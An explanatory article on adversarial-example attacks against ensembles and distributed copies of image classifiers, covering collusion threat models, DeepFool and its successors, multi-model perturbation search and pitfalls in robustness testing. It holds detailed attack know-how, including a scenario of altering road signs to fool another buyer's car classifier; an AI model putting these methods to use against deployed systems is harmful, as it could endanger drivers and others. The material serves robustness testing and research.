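# Collusion attacks on ensembles of classifiers by minimal-perturbation search

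## What is attacked, by whom, and what counts as success

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a well-trained classifier return the wrong class. They call the altered input an adversarial example. Most work concerns one attacker and one classifier, but classifiers often come in groups. A company may run several and combine their answers, or competing manufacturers may each build their own for the same job. A seller may issue a slightly different copy of one classifier to every buyer, in the hope that an adversarial example found on one copy will fail on the others. In a collusion attack, an attacker gets around this precaution by pooling several copies and searching for an input that will also fool a copy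 outside the pool.

The attack builds on minimal-perturbation search, a family of methods for finding the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier err. Researchers developed these methods against single classifiers and later applied them to several at once, nearly always with images as inputs.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, d is 3,072 because each pixel has three colour values. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, k(x) = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x). Many networks end with a softmax, which rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 without changing their order.

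The margin at x is the score of the current class minus the score of its strongest rival. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning the top two classes tie. Margins are in units of score, even when they are called distances. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) uses "distance to decision boundary" for the gap between the two highest softmax scores, and puts this gap at 0.9 or more for a typical clean image far from the boundary. The gap alone does not determine how much the image must change before the class flips, because that also depends on how fast the scores change as the pixels change. The gradient measures this rate.

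NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples as modified test inputs that stay similar to the original, for instance under some distance metric, but change the prediction to one the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), formulates the attacker's task as finding the perturbation r with the smallest size ‖r‖ such that the classifier's prediction k(x + r) differs from k(x) and every pixel stays within its legal range. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class chosen in advance, which is harder. One way to run an untargeted attack is to try several target classes and keep the smallest perturbation.

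The meaning of "smallest" depends on the norm. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. In a 32 by 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to an L2 perturbation of 1.0 can change all 3,072 values by about 0.018 each, or change one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 0.018 allows only the first of these.

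Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples*, divide the L2 norm of the perturbation by the square root of d to make images of different resolutions comparable, and scale pixels from 0 to 1. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, uses the same division but scales pixels from 0 to 255, so the same figure represents a change 255 times smaller there.

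### What the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, and can compute gradients directly. According to NIST, the main reason to assume this much access is to test a system against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Those outputs may be full scores or only the winning class, and researchers call the latter hard-label access. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

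A black-box attacker can work without the model's gradients because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another with a similar task. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. The attacker queries the victim's model, trains a clone on its answers, attacks the clone with white-box methods and uses the resulting adversarial examples on the victim's model. On image classifiers this often has only limited success, because the perturbation overfits the clone.

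A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. There may be no adversarial input within the permitted distance, or there may be one that the search missed because the gradients led it away, an effect known as gradient masking. The distinction matters for distributed copies because one way to make them differ is to add components, called attractors, that draw the attacker's search towards errors peculiar to one copy. To tell robustness from masking, a tester needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Testing with an attack that predates the defence and ignores it tends to overestimate robustness.

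### Four goals that are easy to confuse

Suppose several classifiers all assign an input x to its correct class y, and an attacker adds a perturbation r to x. The definition of success depends on which predictions have to change.

An ensemble combines its members' outputs into one prediction by averaging their scores, taking a vote or picking a member at random. The attacker succeeds if the combined prediction is wrong, whichever members err. Random picking is a partial exception, since the attacker cannot know which member will be picked. For this case, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) defines the best attack as the noise that minimises the highest accuracy among the classifiers in the set.

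In a model set, each classifier gives its own prediction and no rule combines them, as when several manufacturers sell rival products. The attacker wants every classifier to err. Megyeri and colleagues point out that earlier attacks treated the group as a single model, so some members could still answer correctly as long as the joint decision was wrong. In their companion paper, they also let the attacker specify which lists of predictions are acceptable, such as the same wrong class from every model or a different wrong class from each. The latter might suit "a nihilist who wants to achieve chaotic behavior".

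The attacker may instead want to fool a chosen subset of the classifiers and leave the rest correct. Megyeri and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants one manufacturer's product to fail while competing products keep working. This goal can be impossible, since no perturbation of any size will make two identical classifiers disagree.

Finally, the attacker may hold some copies and want to fool one they do not hold. The attack succeeds only if it fools that copy, but the attacker can search using only the copies they hold. Similarity between copies helps the attacker in this case, because when all copies are identical, any input that fools one fools them all.

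An example with three classifiers and invented numbers shows how these goals differ. Classifiers A, B and C each receive an altered photograph of a stop sign and divide a total score of 1 between "stop" and "give way". A classifier errs when its score for "stop" falls below 0.5. The attacker has copies of A and B, but C belongs to somebody else.

| Input | Score for "stop" (A, B, C) | Average fooled | Majority vote fooled | All three fooled | Only A fooled | Unseen C fooled |
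|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05, 0.55, 0.60 | yes (0.40) | no | no | yes | no |
| Q | 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 | no (0.52) | yes | no | no | no |
| R | 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 | yes (0.37) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| S | 0.55, 0.20, 0.40 | yes (0.38) | yes | no | no | yes |

Input P defeats averaging because A is wrong by enough to outweigh two correct answers, but it would fail against a majority vote. Q defeats a majority vote because A and B are both wrong, but they are only just wrong, so it fails against averaging. Q also fools both of the attacker's own copies but has no effect on C, which is the usual way for an attack on an unseen copy to fail. R fools all three members, so it looks like the best of the four inputs, but it is useless if the attacker wants to discredit A alone. If the ensemble picked a member at random, P would succeed one time in three, Q and S two times in three, and R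 always.

An input that fools every member of an ensemble also fools their average if there are only two classes, but not necessarily if there are more. Suppose three members each give 0.4 to "stop" and 0.6 to a different wrong sign. Every member errs, but the average gives 0.4 to "stop" and 0.2 to each wrong sign, so the ensemble is right. If all members choose the same wrong class, the average is wrong too.

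### Where the word "collusion" comes from

The term "collusion attack" comes from digital watermarking. A distributor who sells software, films or music can hide a different mark, or fingerprint, in every copy, and so trace a pirated copy to the customer who leaked it. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, by Boneh and Shaw, describes how customers can compare their copies, locate the mark from the differences, and alter it to hide who they are. An even simpler method for pictures and sound is to average the copies, and *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, by Trappe, Wu and Liu, starts from this attack. If each copy is the same picture plus its own faint mark, the average of ten copies contains the picture at full strength and each mark at a tenth of its strength.

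The number of copies colluders need depends on the marks. In *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks*, Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues (1998) noted that under many schemes, colluders could easily produce a clean copy from a small, fixed number of marked ones. They also proved that if the components of the marks are normally distributed, the number of copies needed for a non-negligible chance of erasing the marks grows at least in proportion to √(n / ln m), where n is the length of a mark and m is the number of copies in circulation.

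The analogy with classifiers is close. The seller's original classifier corresponds to the picture, and the alterations that make each copy different correspond to the marks. When attackers average the outputs of several copies, the alterations partly cancel and the boundary that all copies share becomes clearer. But watermark colluders want to remove the evidence against themselves, while attackers who pool classifiers want to make somebody else's copy fail.

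The colluders in both cases are people. They may be several buyers who share what they have, or one person who bought the same product under several names. Each classifier only turns inputs into scores and does not cooperate with the others.

### A seller, many buyers and a road sign

Zhang and colleagues describe the situation in which such pooling makes sense. A seller trains an original classifier and issues a different copy to every buyer, inside a device or as a remote service. One buyer is malicious and wants another buyer's copy to misclassify a given input. In their example, the attacker alters a road sign so that the classifier in his or her own car misreads it, then waits for the victim to drive past.

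Attackers can query a copy they own far more often than the victim's copy. If the classifier is in a car, a search for an adversarial example might need something like 10,000 probes, and each probe means starting the vehicle, feeding a crafted input to its sensors and watching the result, perhaps with some parts dismantled. Attackers can do this to their own car, but they can give the victim's car only one or a few inputs. More generally, Zhang and colleagues regard about a million queries to one's own copy as feasible. Both kinds of access are hard-label, because the seller keeps the parameters on a server or inside tamper-resistant hardware. The attacker may know how the seller trained the original and generates copies, but not the training data or the random seeds that make each copy unique.

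An attacker with a single copy can only find an input that fools it and try the same input on the victim's copy. Zhang and colleagues call this a replication attack and treat it as an easy special case of transfer, since the copies share an architecture and training data. They measure it by the replication rate, which is the share of inputs fooling the attacker's copy that also fool the victim's. When they trained copies separately on German traffic signs, changing only the random seed, one hard-label attack fooled the attacker's own copy on 99.1% of images, but only 5.4% of those successes carried over to another copy. Other combinations of attack and dataset gave replication rates of up to 27.0%.

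A rate of 5.4% is low for a single try, but an attacker who could present five different altered signs would have about a 24% chance that at least one works, if their chances were independent (they probably are not quite). The risk therefore varies fairly widely depending on how many inputs "one or a few" means. The experiments also fed small digital images straight into the classifier, so the replication rates do not account for the changing distances and light in which a camera would capture a sign by a real road.

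### What a tester must settle first

Before running any tests, a tester should write down which predictions have to change and which have to stay the same. For an ensemble, the tester should also write down the combining rule, because the same input can fool an ensemble that averages its members' outputs but not one that takes a vote.

For distributed copies, the tester needs to specify what access the attacker has to the copies in the pool and, separately, to the victim's copy. Published tests do not always match their own threat models. Zhang and colleagues assume hard-label access but run their pooled attack, an adaptation of the single-model search DeepFool, with full knowledge of the parameters, on the grounds that a strong attacker could reverse-engineer them. This is a reasonable worst case, but it does not measure what a buyer with only hard-label access could do. The tester should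 also decide whether the attacker knows about the defence.

What counts as success depends on the norm, the pixel scale and the size of the perturbation. A tester can set a size limit and count successes, as the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues does in its single-copy tests with an L2 limit of 1.0, or set no limit and report how large the successful perturbations were, as Megyeri and colleagues do. A success rate without a size limit means very little, because a large enough change would make a stop sign look like a different sign to human drivers too.

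Finally, the tester must specify how many copies the attacker holds. The 2023 experiments used up to forty copies with white-box access, but the hard-label attack could not handle a large pool, so its tests stopped at ten copies on one dataset and eight on the other. Each extra copy also requires another purchase or false account, so a tester who expects buyers to hold two or three copies should report the result for two or three, regardless of the result for forty.

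## Finding the smallest perturbation that fools one classifier

Zhang and colleagues adapted their pooled attack from DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015) as a white-box search against a single classifier. The method treats the decision boundary as flat, moves the input there by the shortest path, and repeats the process from the new point. This works surprisingly well, but it overestimates the distance to the boundary by an amount that depends on the classifier.

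### The distance to a flat boundary

A classifier can separate two classes with a single score f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Its decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. If the classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The boundary is then a hyperplane, or a straight line in two dimensions.

Moving from x to x + r changes the score by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). The product w·r can never be larger in size than ‖w‖ times ‖r‖. Any r that reaches the boundary must therefore have a length of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and it has exactly that length only if it runs parallel to w, at right angles to the boundary. Writing r as a multiple of w and solving for the multiple gives

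r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Let f(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 10 and start at the origin, where f = −10. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the distance to the line f = 0 is 10/5 = 2. The smallest perturbation that reaches the line is (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and lands on the line because 3.6 + 6.4 = 10.

### Following a curved boundary

Near any point x, a smooth score behaves almost like a linear one, f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·r, where the gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of the weights. This replacement is the linearisation. The DeepFool step is the same formula with the gradient in it:

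r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If the boundary is curved, this step usually misses it, so DeepFool linearises the classifier again at the new point and repeats the step until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that with two classes this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, applied to one equation with many unknowns.

Suppose the boundary is the ellipse a² + 4b² = 4, so that f(a, b) = a² + 4b² − 4, and the search starts outside it at (2, 2). The gradient (2a, 8b) is (4, 16) at the start, so the first step is −(16/272) × (4, 16), or about (−0.24, −0.94).

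| Round | Point reached | f at that point | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (2.000, 2.000) | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 3.60 | 0.970 |
| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.55 | 1.359 |
| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.02 | 1.442 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00005 | 1.446 |

The search ends near (1.57, 0.62), which is 1.446 from the start. The nearest point on the ellipse, near (1.39, 0.72), is only 1.419 from the start. The search misses it because each step follows the gradient at the current point without accounting for the original input. At (2, 2) the score falls fastest along b, so the first step goes almost straight down, and the later steps don't fully correct for this.

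The example also shows why DeepFool needs to enlarge the perturbation it finds. The score here is bowl-shaped, so its linear approximation always places the boundary a little too close. Every step therefore stops short, and the search gets arbitrarily close to the boundary without changing the class. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02 in their experiments. In the example, this moves the point to (1.56, 0.59), just inside the ellipse, and lengthens the perturbation to 1.475, about 4% more than the minimum.

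A perturbation that changes the class shows that the minimum is no larger than that perturbation, but a smaller one might also work. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance returned by any iterative gradient search is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum. A tester who reads 1.475 as the distance to the boundary may think the classifier is safer than it is. A matching lower bound would require a proof that no adversarial input lies closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their own method as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the optimal perturbation.

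### Many classes and other norms

With more than two classes, the input lies in a region with one possible boundary for each other class. If all scores are linear, these boundaries are hyperplanes and the region is a polyhedron, so the minimal perturbation goes straight to the nearest face. DeepFool linearises every boundary at the current point and picks the nearest one.

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose one class trails the top class by 1 point and the gap closes by 0.5 points per unit of distance. Its boundary is 2 units away. Another class trails by 3 points, but its gap closes by 3 points per unit, so its boundary is 1 unit away. The method therefore converts each score gap into a distance by dividing it by the length of a gradient.

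The full algorithm for an input x with current class c runs as follows.

1. Set the current point to x.
2. For every other class k, compute the score gap gₖ = fₖ − f_c at the current point and the gradient difference wₖ = ∇fₖ − ∇f_c.
3. Choose the class l with the smallest estimated distance |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖.
4. Add the step |g_l| w_l / ‖w_l‖² to the current point.
5. If the classifier still returns c, go back to step 2. The nearest class may change from one round to the next.
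6. Add up all the steps, multiply the sum by 1.02 and return it.

For other norms, only the distance estimate and the shape of the step change. Under the L-infinity norm, which counts only the largest change to any entry, the smallest step changes every entry by the same amount, each in the direction that narrows the score gap. The distance becomes the score gap divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the flat example that sum is 7, so the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43, and the step is (1.43, 1.43). This point is farther from the origin in straight-line distance than (1.2, 1.6), but its largest coordinate change is 1.43 rather than 1.6. For a general Lp norm, the estimate divides the score gap by the Lq norm of the gradient, where q = p/(p − 1).

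### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They mention eight classifiers in their conclusion but list six in their results. They compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same fixed amount in one step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The other attack, usually called L-BFGS after the optimisation routine it uses, solves a series of optimisation problems that penalise large perturbations.

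The sizes below are the average L2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's L2 length. The times are for one image.

| Classifier | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 110 ms | 100%, 20 ms | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11%, 50 ms | 39%, 10 ms | 12%, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1,100 ms | 12%, 180 ms | 2.4%, over 50 s |
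| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0%, 220 ms | 13%, 50 ms | 3.9%, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27%, 510 ms | 3.5%, 50 ms | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 800 ms | 4.7%, 80 ms | not reported |

The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a laptop, so the ImageNet times can't be compared with the others in the same column. Within each row, DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS and found perturbations between 4% and 23% smaller. It usually changed the class in fewer than three rounds.

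DeepFool's advantage over the fast gradient sign method is much larger, but the test conditions favored DeepFool. The researchers gave the fast gradient sign method one step size per classifier, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, so most images received a larger change than they needed. They also measured its perturbations in the L2 norm, although it spreads its changes evenly over all pixels. On the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, its perturbations were about 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in the L2 norm and about two to three times as large in the L-infinity norm.

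An inaccurate search can also mislead a tester about a defence. The researchers retrained the CIFAR-10 Network in Network on fast gradient sign examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Measurements with DeepFool showed that the network at first became less robust. Measurements with the fast gradient sign method did not show this loss and exaggerated the later effect of the training.

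### How far from minimal, and how to correct it

DeepFool looked accurate in 2015 because other methods at the time were slower or cruder. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) checked DeepFool's output for two properties that every minimal L2 perturbation must have: the perturbed input lies on the decision boundary, and the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle.

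DeepFool fails both checks. If its perturbations ended on the boundary, shrinking them even slightly would restore the original class. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the share of fooled images fell sharply only when the researchers shrank the perturbations to about 90% of their length. Some of the excess is the deliberate 2% overshoot. The rest is probably because the search stops at the first misclassified point, which may lie well beyond the boundary.

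The angle is the bigger problem. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1, but it averaged 0.89 for the small LeNet network, 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a larger network. In the ellipse example, the angle is about 15 degrees and makes the perturbation 2% longer. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to 82 degrees, so on modern networks DeepFool often reaches the boundary at a very shallow angle.

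SuperDeepFool's correction adds one operation to DeepFool. Once DeepFool reaches a boundary point, SuperDeepFool uses the gradient there to find the hyperplane tangent to the boundary, then computes the shortest path from the original input to that hyperplane. DeepFool then resumes from the new position. On the ellipse, the first correction shortens the perturbation from 1.446 to 1.433, the second to 1.425 and the third to 1.422. The true minimum is 1.419.

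On a CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32. Correcting after every DeepFool step worked less well (0.13), as did correcting three times in a row (0.14). The researchers suspect that repeated corrections undo progress towards the boundary. The cosines rose to 0.72 for ResNet-18 and 0.80 for WRN-28-10, so the corrected perturbations are still not quite minimal.

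How much the correction gains should depend on how strongly the boundary curves. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this curvature around CIFAR-10 images. They found that the boundary curves more in the directions where it is closest than in random directions. Attacks take these closest directions, so the curvature makes linearisation less accurate for them. Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) made the boundary flatter. The SuperDeepFool tests on ImageNet fit this finding. DeepFool's median perturbation was 3.4 times that of the corrected method on a normally trained ResNet-50, and 1.7 times on an adversarially trained one. But the ratio was nearly 4 on a robust MNIST model, so a tester cannot assume that DeepFool is accurate on a hardened classifier.

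### The methods available today

Several other methods search for the same minimum, and they differ mainly in how they trade off keeping the perturbation small against making the classifier choose a wrong class.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that causes misclassification by minimising a sum of two terms. *TabAttackBench* (2025) gives these as the size of the perturbation and a weight c times a measure of how far the input is from being misclassified. If c is too small, the perturbation stays too small to change the predicted class, and if c is too large, the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation for several values of c, which makes it very slow.

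Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) avoids the weight by handling the perturbation's direction and length separately. The gradient sets the direction, while the length shrinks after each success and grows after each failure. Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends this idea to other norms. Fast adaptive boundary (FAB), like DeepFool, estimates the boundary from gradients and projects onto the estimate, but it is also designed to stay near the boundary while keeping the perturbation small. ALMA returns to a weighted sum but adjusts the weight as it runs, so one run is enough.

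Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all of these with DeepFool and SuperDeepFool. The table gives the median L2 perturbation, for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
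| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

For anyone attacking many copies, the gradient counts in brackets may matter as much as the perturbation sizes. If a search against forty copies needed as many rounds as a search against one, each CIFAR-10 image would require 3.6 million gradients with Carlini-Wagner and 1,000 with SuperDeepFool.

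The designers of the winning method reported these figures themselves. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a more neutral comparison. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. Each attack was scored out of 100 by how close it came to the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. For L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, DDN tied for the highest score with 92.9, and FMN scored 90.8. Two library versions of DeepFool were among the worst, with 40.6 and 32.3. The better of the two used only about 500 of its 2,000 passes because DeepFool stops at the first success.

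DDN leads on ImageNet in AttackBench but trails FAB, FMN and ALMA in the table above. Differences in software may partly explain this. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code for APGD, a strong attack, scored 36.2 on ImageNet while a library version scored 95.9, apparently because the two optimise different loss functions by default. They also found versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner that need two backward passes per step where one would do. The budget counts forward and backward passes together, so each step uses three passes instead of two, and these attacks get about a third fewer steps. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods may therefore be due more to their code than to the methods themselves.

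Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks discard the length of the gradient or otherwise project it, and none uses a fixed step size. A search that shortens its steps as it goes can settle close to the boundary, while one with a fixed step would keep jumping over it.

By 2026, benchmarks had largely stopped including DeepFool. The pool of attacks tested by Scionis and colleagues includes DDN, FMN and ALMA, but not DeepFool, FAB or Carlini-Wagner. It also includes APGDmin, their adaptation of APGD, which originally searched within a fixed perturbation limit. APGDmin starts from a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, as a single DeepFool step does, and then shrinks or widens its search radius much as FMN does. Their procedure for selecting the best combination of attacks for L2 perturbations chose ALMA, APGDmin and a method called PDGD, but not DDN. SuperDeepFool appears in neither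 benchmark, so its lead has not been independently confirmed.

Outside the benchmarks, people still use the older searches, often because they need a boundary point that is close but does not have to be the nearest. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) uses Carlini-Wagner to find boundary points that help an owner recognise a stolen model. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs DeepFool on inputs already identified as adversarial, pushing them over the nearest boundary to correct their label. *MiniFool* (2025), a search for physics data, redefines the size of a perturbation to account for the measurement uncertainty of each input value. It needs more computation than many other attacks.

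A tester can run two or three different searches and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image, which makes the choice easier than the rankings suggest. Every successful result is an upper bound, so extra searches can only improve the estimate. For the L2 norm, ALMA or FMN together with SuperDeepFool would be a sensible set. DeepFool alone is good enough for a quick look or as a base to build on, but I would not report its distances as a measure of robustness.

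### How a search fails

Any classifier that ever returns more than one class can be fooled if the perturbation can be any size. If an attack without a size limit fools fewer than 100% of images, its search has therefore failed on the rest. One of the DeepFool versions in AttackBench fooled only 84.9%, and we can't infer from this how robust the classifier is on the other 15.1%.

A common cause of failure in DeepFool is a gradient that is zero or tiny. The step divides by the squared length of the gradient, so a zero gradient leaves it undefined and a tiny one can make it far too large. Softmax scores can cause this even in an ordinary classifier. Suppose the raw score of the current class is 10 points ahead of its only rival, and the gap closes by 1 point per unit of distance. The boundary is 10 units away, and DeepFool finds it in one step if it uses the raw scores. After a softmax, the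 gap is 0.9999 and barely changes near the input, so the same formula gives a step of about 11,000 units. The search should therefore use the raw scores whenever they are available.

Some defences produce bad gradients too, by design or by accident. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) distinguish gradients that vanish, gradients that are hard to compute because of a non-differentiable operation such as rounding, and gradients obscured by random operations. They note that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on such gradient masking, and that other researchers bypassed them shortly after the acceptance decisions.

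Running a second search often exposes the problem. On the robust MNIST model mentioned above, Carlini-Wagner fooled only 4.6% of images after 90,000 gradient computations per image. SuperDeepFool and ALMA fooled all of them, with median perturbations of 1.37 and 1.26. Someone who ran only Carlini-Wagner would have thought the model almost unbreakable. DeepFool fooled 93.4%, but with a median perturbation of 5.31. Another warning sign is a result that keeps improving with more computation. FMN fooled 67.8% of images on this model with 100 iterations and 89% with 1,000, so 100 iterations were clearly too few.

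A step can also be too long for the linear approximation even when the gradient is correct. In the ellipse example, a search that starts inside at (0.1, 0), near the centre, is about 1.0 from the nearest boundary point, which is almost straight up. The gradient is (0.2, 0), which is short and points sideways, so the DeepFool step is 19.95 units long. It lands far outside the ellipse, where the class is different, and the search stops with a perturbation about twenty times the minimum. Moving back along the same line to the boundary reduces the perturbation to 1.9, still nearly twice the minimum because the direction was wrong. Limiting the length of each step guards against such large overshoots.

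Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give conditions that guarantee the two-class search converges to the boundary. The length of the gradient must stay above some value ζ, the gradient must change by no more than β per unit of distance, and the boundary must be closer than (ζ/β)². The start near the centre of the ellipse violates these conditions badly. Even when the conditions hold, the search may reach the boundary at the wrong place.

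Stopping just short of the boundary is a milder failure, and the overshoot usually fixes it. Longari (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, keeps the overshoot when applying DeepFool to network traffic in vehicles, and tries several sizes. An input that has barely crossed the boundary is still fragile. Graphics cards add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, and *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) argues that decision boundaries are sensitive to this variation. Saving the image is a greater risk. An L2 perturbation of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.0018. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour, and rounding to the nearest level can shift a value by up to 0.002, so the perturbation could vanish completely. Real perturbations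 are uneven, so some of their entries would survive, but a tester who wants to claim that an attack works on image files should save the image, load it again and check the class.

The basic DeepFool formula ignores the legal range of pixel values. Suppose that in the flat example neither coordinate may exceed 1.5. The ideal step leads to (1.2, 1.6), and cutting the second value back to 1.5 leaves f at −0.4, so the class does not change. If the search continues and cuts back after every step, each round removes only 36% of the remaining gap, because most of the step goes into the coordinate already at its limit. The best legal point is (1.33, 1.5), at a distance of 2.007, and a search that accounted for the limit could go there directly. Longari reports the same difficulty with traffic data, where forcing each step back to a valid input may hinder convergence.

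This problem can be common with images. Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into their search for the nearest boundary points, then looked for the boundary in random directions between those points. Up to 60% of the directions met the boundary only outside the legal range for the normally trained network, and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Perturbation sizes are therefore not comparable between a search that ignores the range and one that enforces it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clipped their images to the range from 0 to 1 before comparing SuperDeepFool with other attacks.

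## Fooling several classifiers with one perturbation

DeepFool moves an input across the boundary of one classifier. To fool every classifier in a set, a single perturbation has to cross a boundary of each one, and those boundaries may lie in different directions. In *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, Megyeri and colleagues extend the DeepFool step to this case. In one of their examples, after a single perturbation too faint to see, six image classifiers labelled a photograph of a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, as a bison, a balloon, a pole, an acorn, a washbasin and a custard apple.

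### One inequality for each classifier

The attacker first chooses a target pattern, which is a list with one class for each model. Suppose model i should return class pᵢ, and let kᵢ be the highest-scoring class other than pᵢ. The model returns pᵢ once the score for pᵢ overtakes the score for kᵢ. Linearising both scores at the current input turns this condition into an inequality for the perturbation r:

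uᵢ · r ≥ gᵢ

The direction uᵢ is the gradient of the target's score minus the gradient of the rival's score, scaled to length 1. The gap gᵢ is the difference between the two scores divided by the length of that gradient difference before scaling, so it is the distance from the input to the model's linearised boundary.

With m models there are m such inequalities, and the attacker wants the shortest r that satisfies all of them. Minimising a squared length under linear constraints is a quadratic programme, which existing software solves exactly. Each inequality restricts r to the far side of one hyperplane, and the solution is the nearest point on the far side of all of them. With one model, the solution is the DeepFool step.

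Each inequality compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class at the current point. With a thousand classes, a third class may overtake both during the step. The search linearises again after every step, so the next round's inequality uses the new highest-scoring class.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* shows that n linear classifiers with k classes divide the input space into as many as kⁿ convex regions, one for each list of predictions. Six classifiers with a thousand classes give 10¹⁸ possible lists. An attacker who targets one or a few specific lists needs to solve only one quadratic programme for each. But an attacker who cannot fool every classifier within the size limit may want to find the best combination that is still achievable. That problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow with the input dimension, even with two classes and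 linear classifiers, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

### Three cheaper steps

Megyeri and colleagues approximate the solution to the quadratic programme in one of three ways, all of which ignore any model that already returns its target class. Solving it exactly would require running a solver in every round, and the linear inequalities can have no common solution even when the real, curved boundaries have one.

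MAX picks the model with the largest gap, say model j, and takes a DeepFool step for that model alone:

r = gⱼ uⱼ

AVG combines all the directions, weighted by their gaps, into v = Σ gᵢ uᵢ. It then moves along v by the largest gap:

r = gⱼ v / ‖v‖

No shorter step could bring model j to its boundary, so AVG's first step is never longer than the flat problem requires, though it may well be too short.

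PINV, named after the pseudoinverse, replaces every inequality with an equation and heads for the point where all the boundaries meet. If the matrix W has the directions uᵢ as its rows and g is the list of gaps, the equations are W r = g. An image has far more dimensions than there are models, so the equations normally have infinitely many solutions. When the directions are linearly independent, the shortest solution is

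r = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ g

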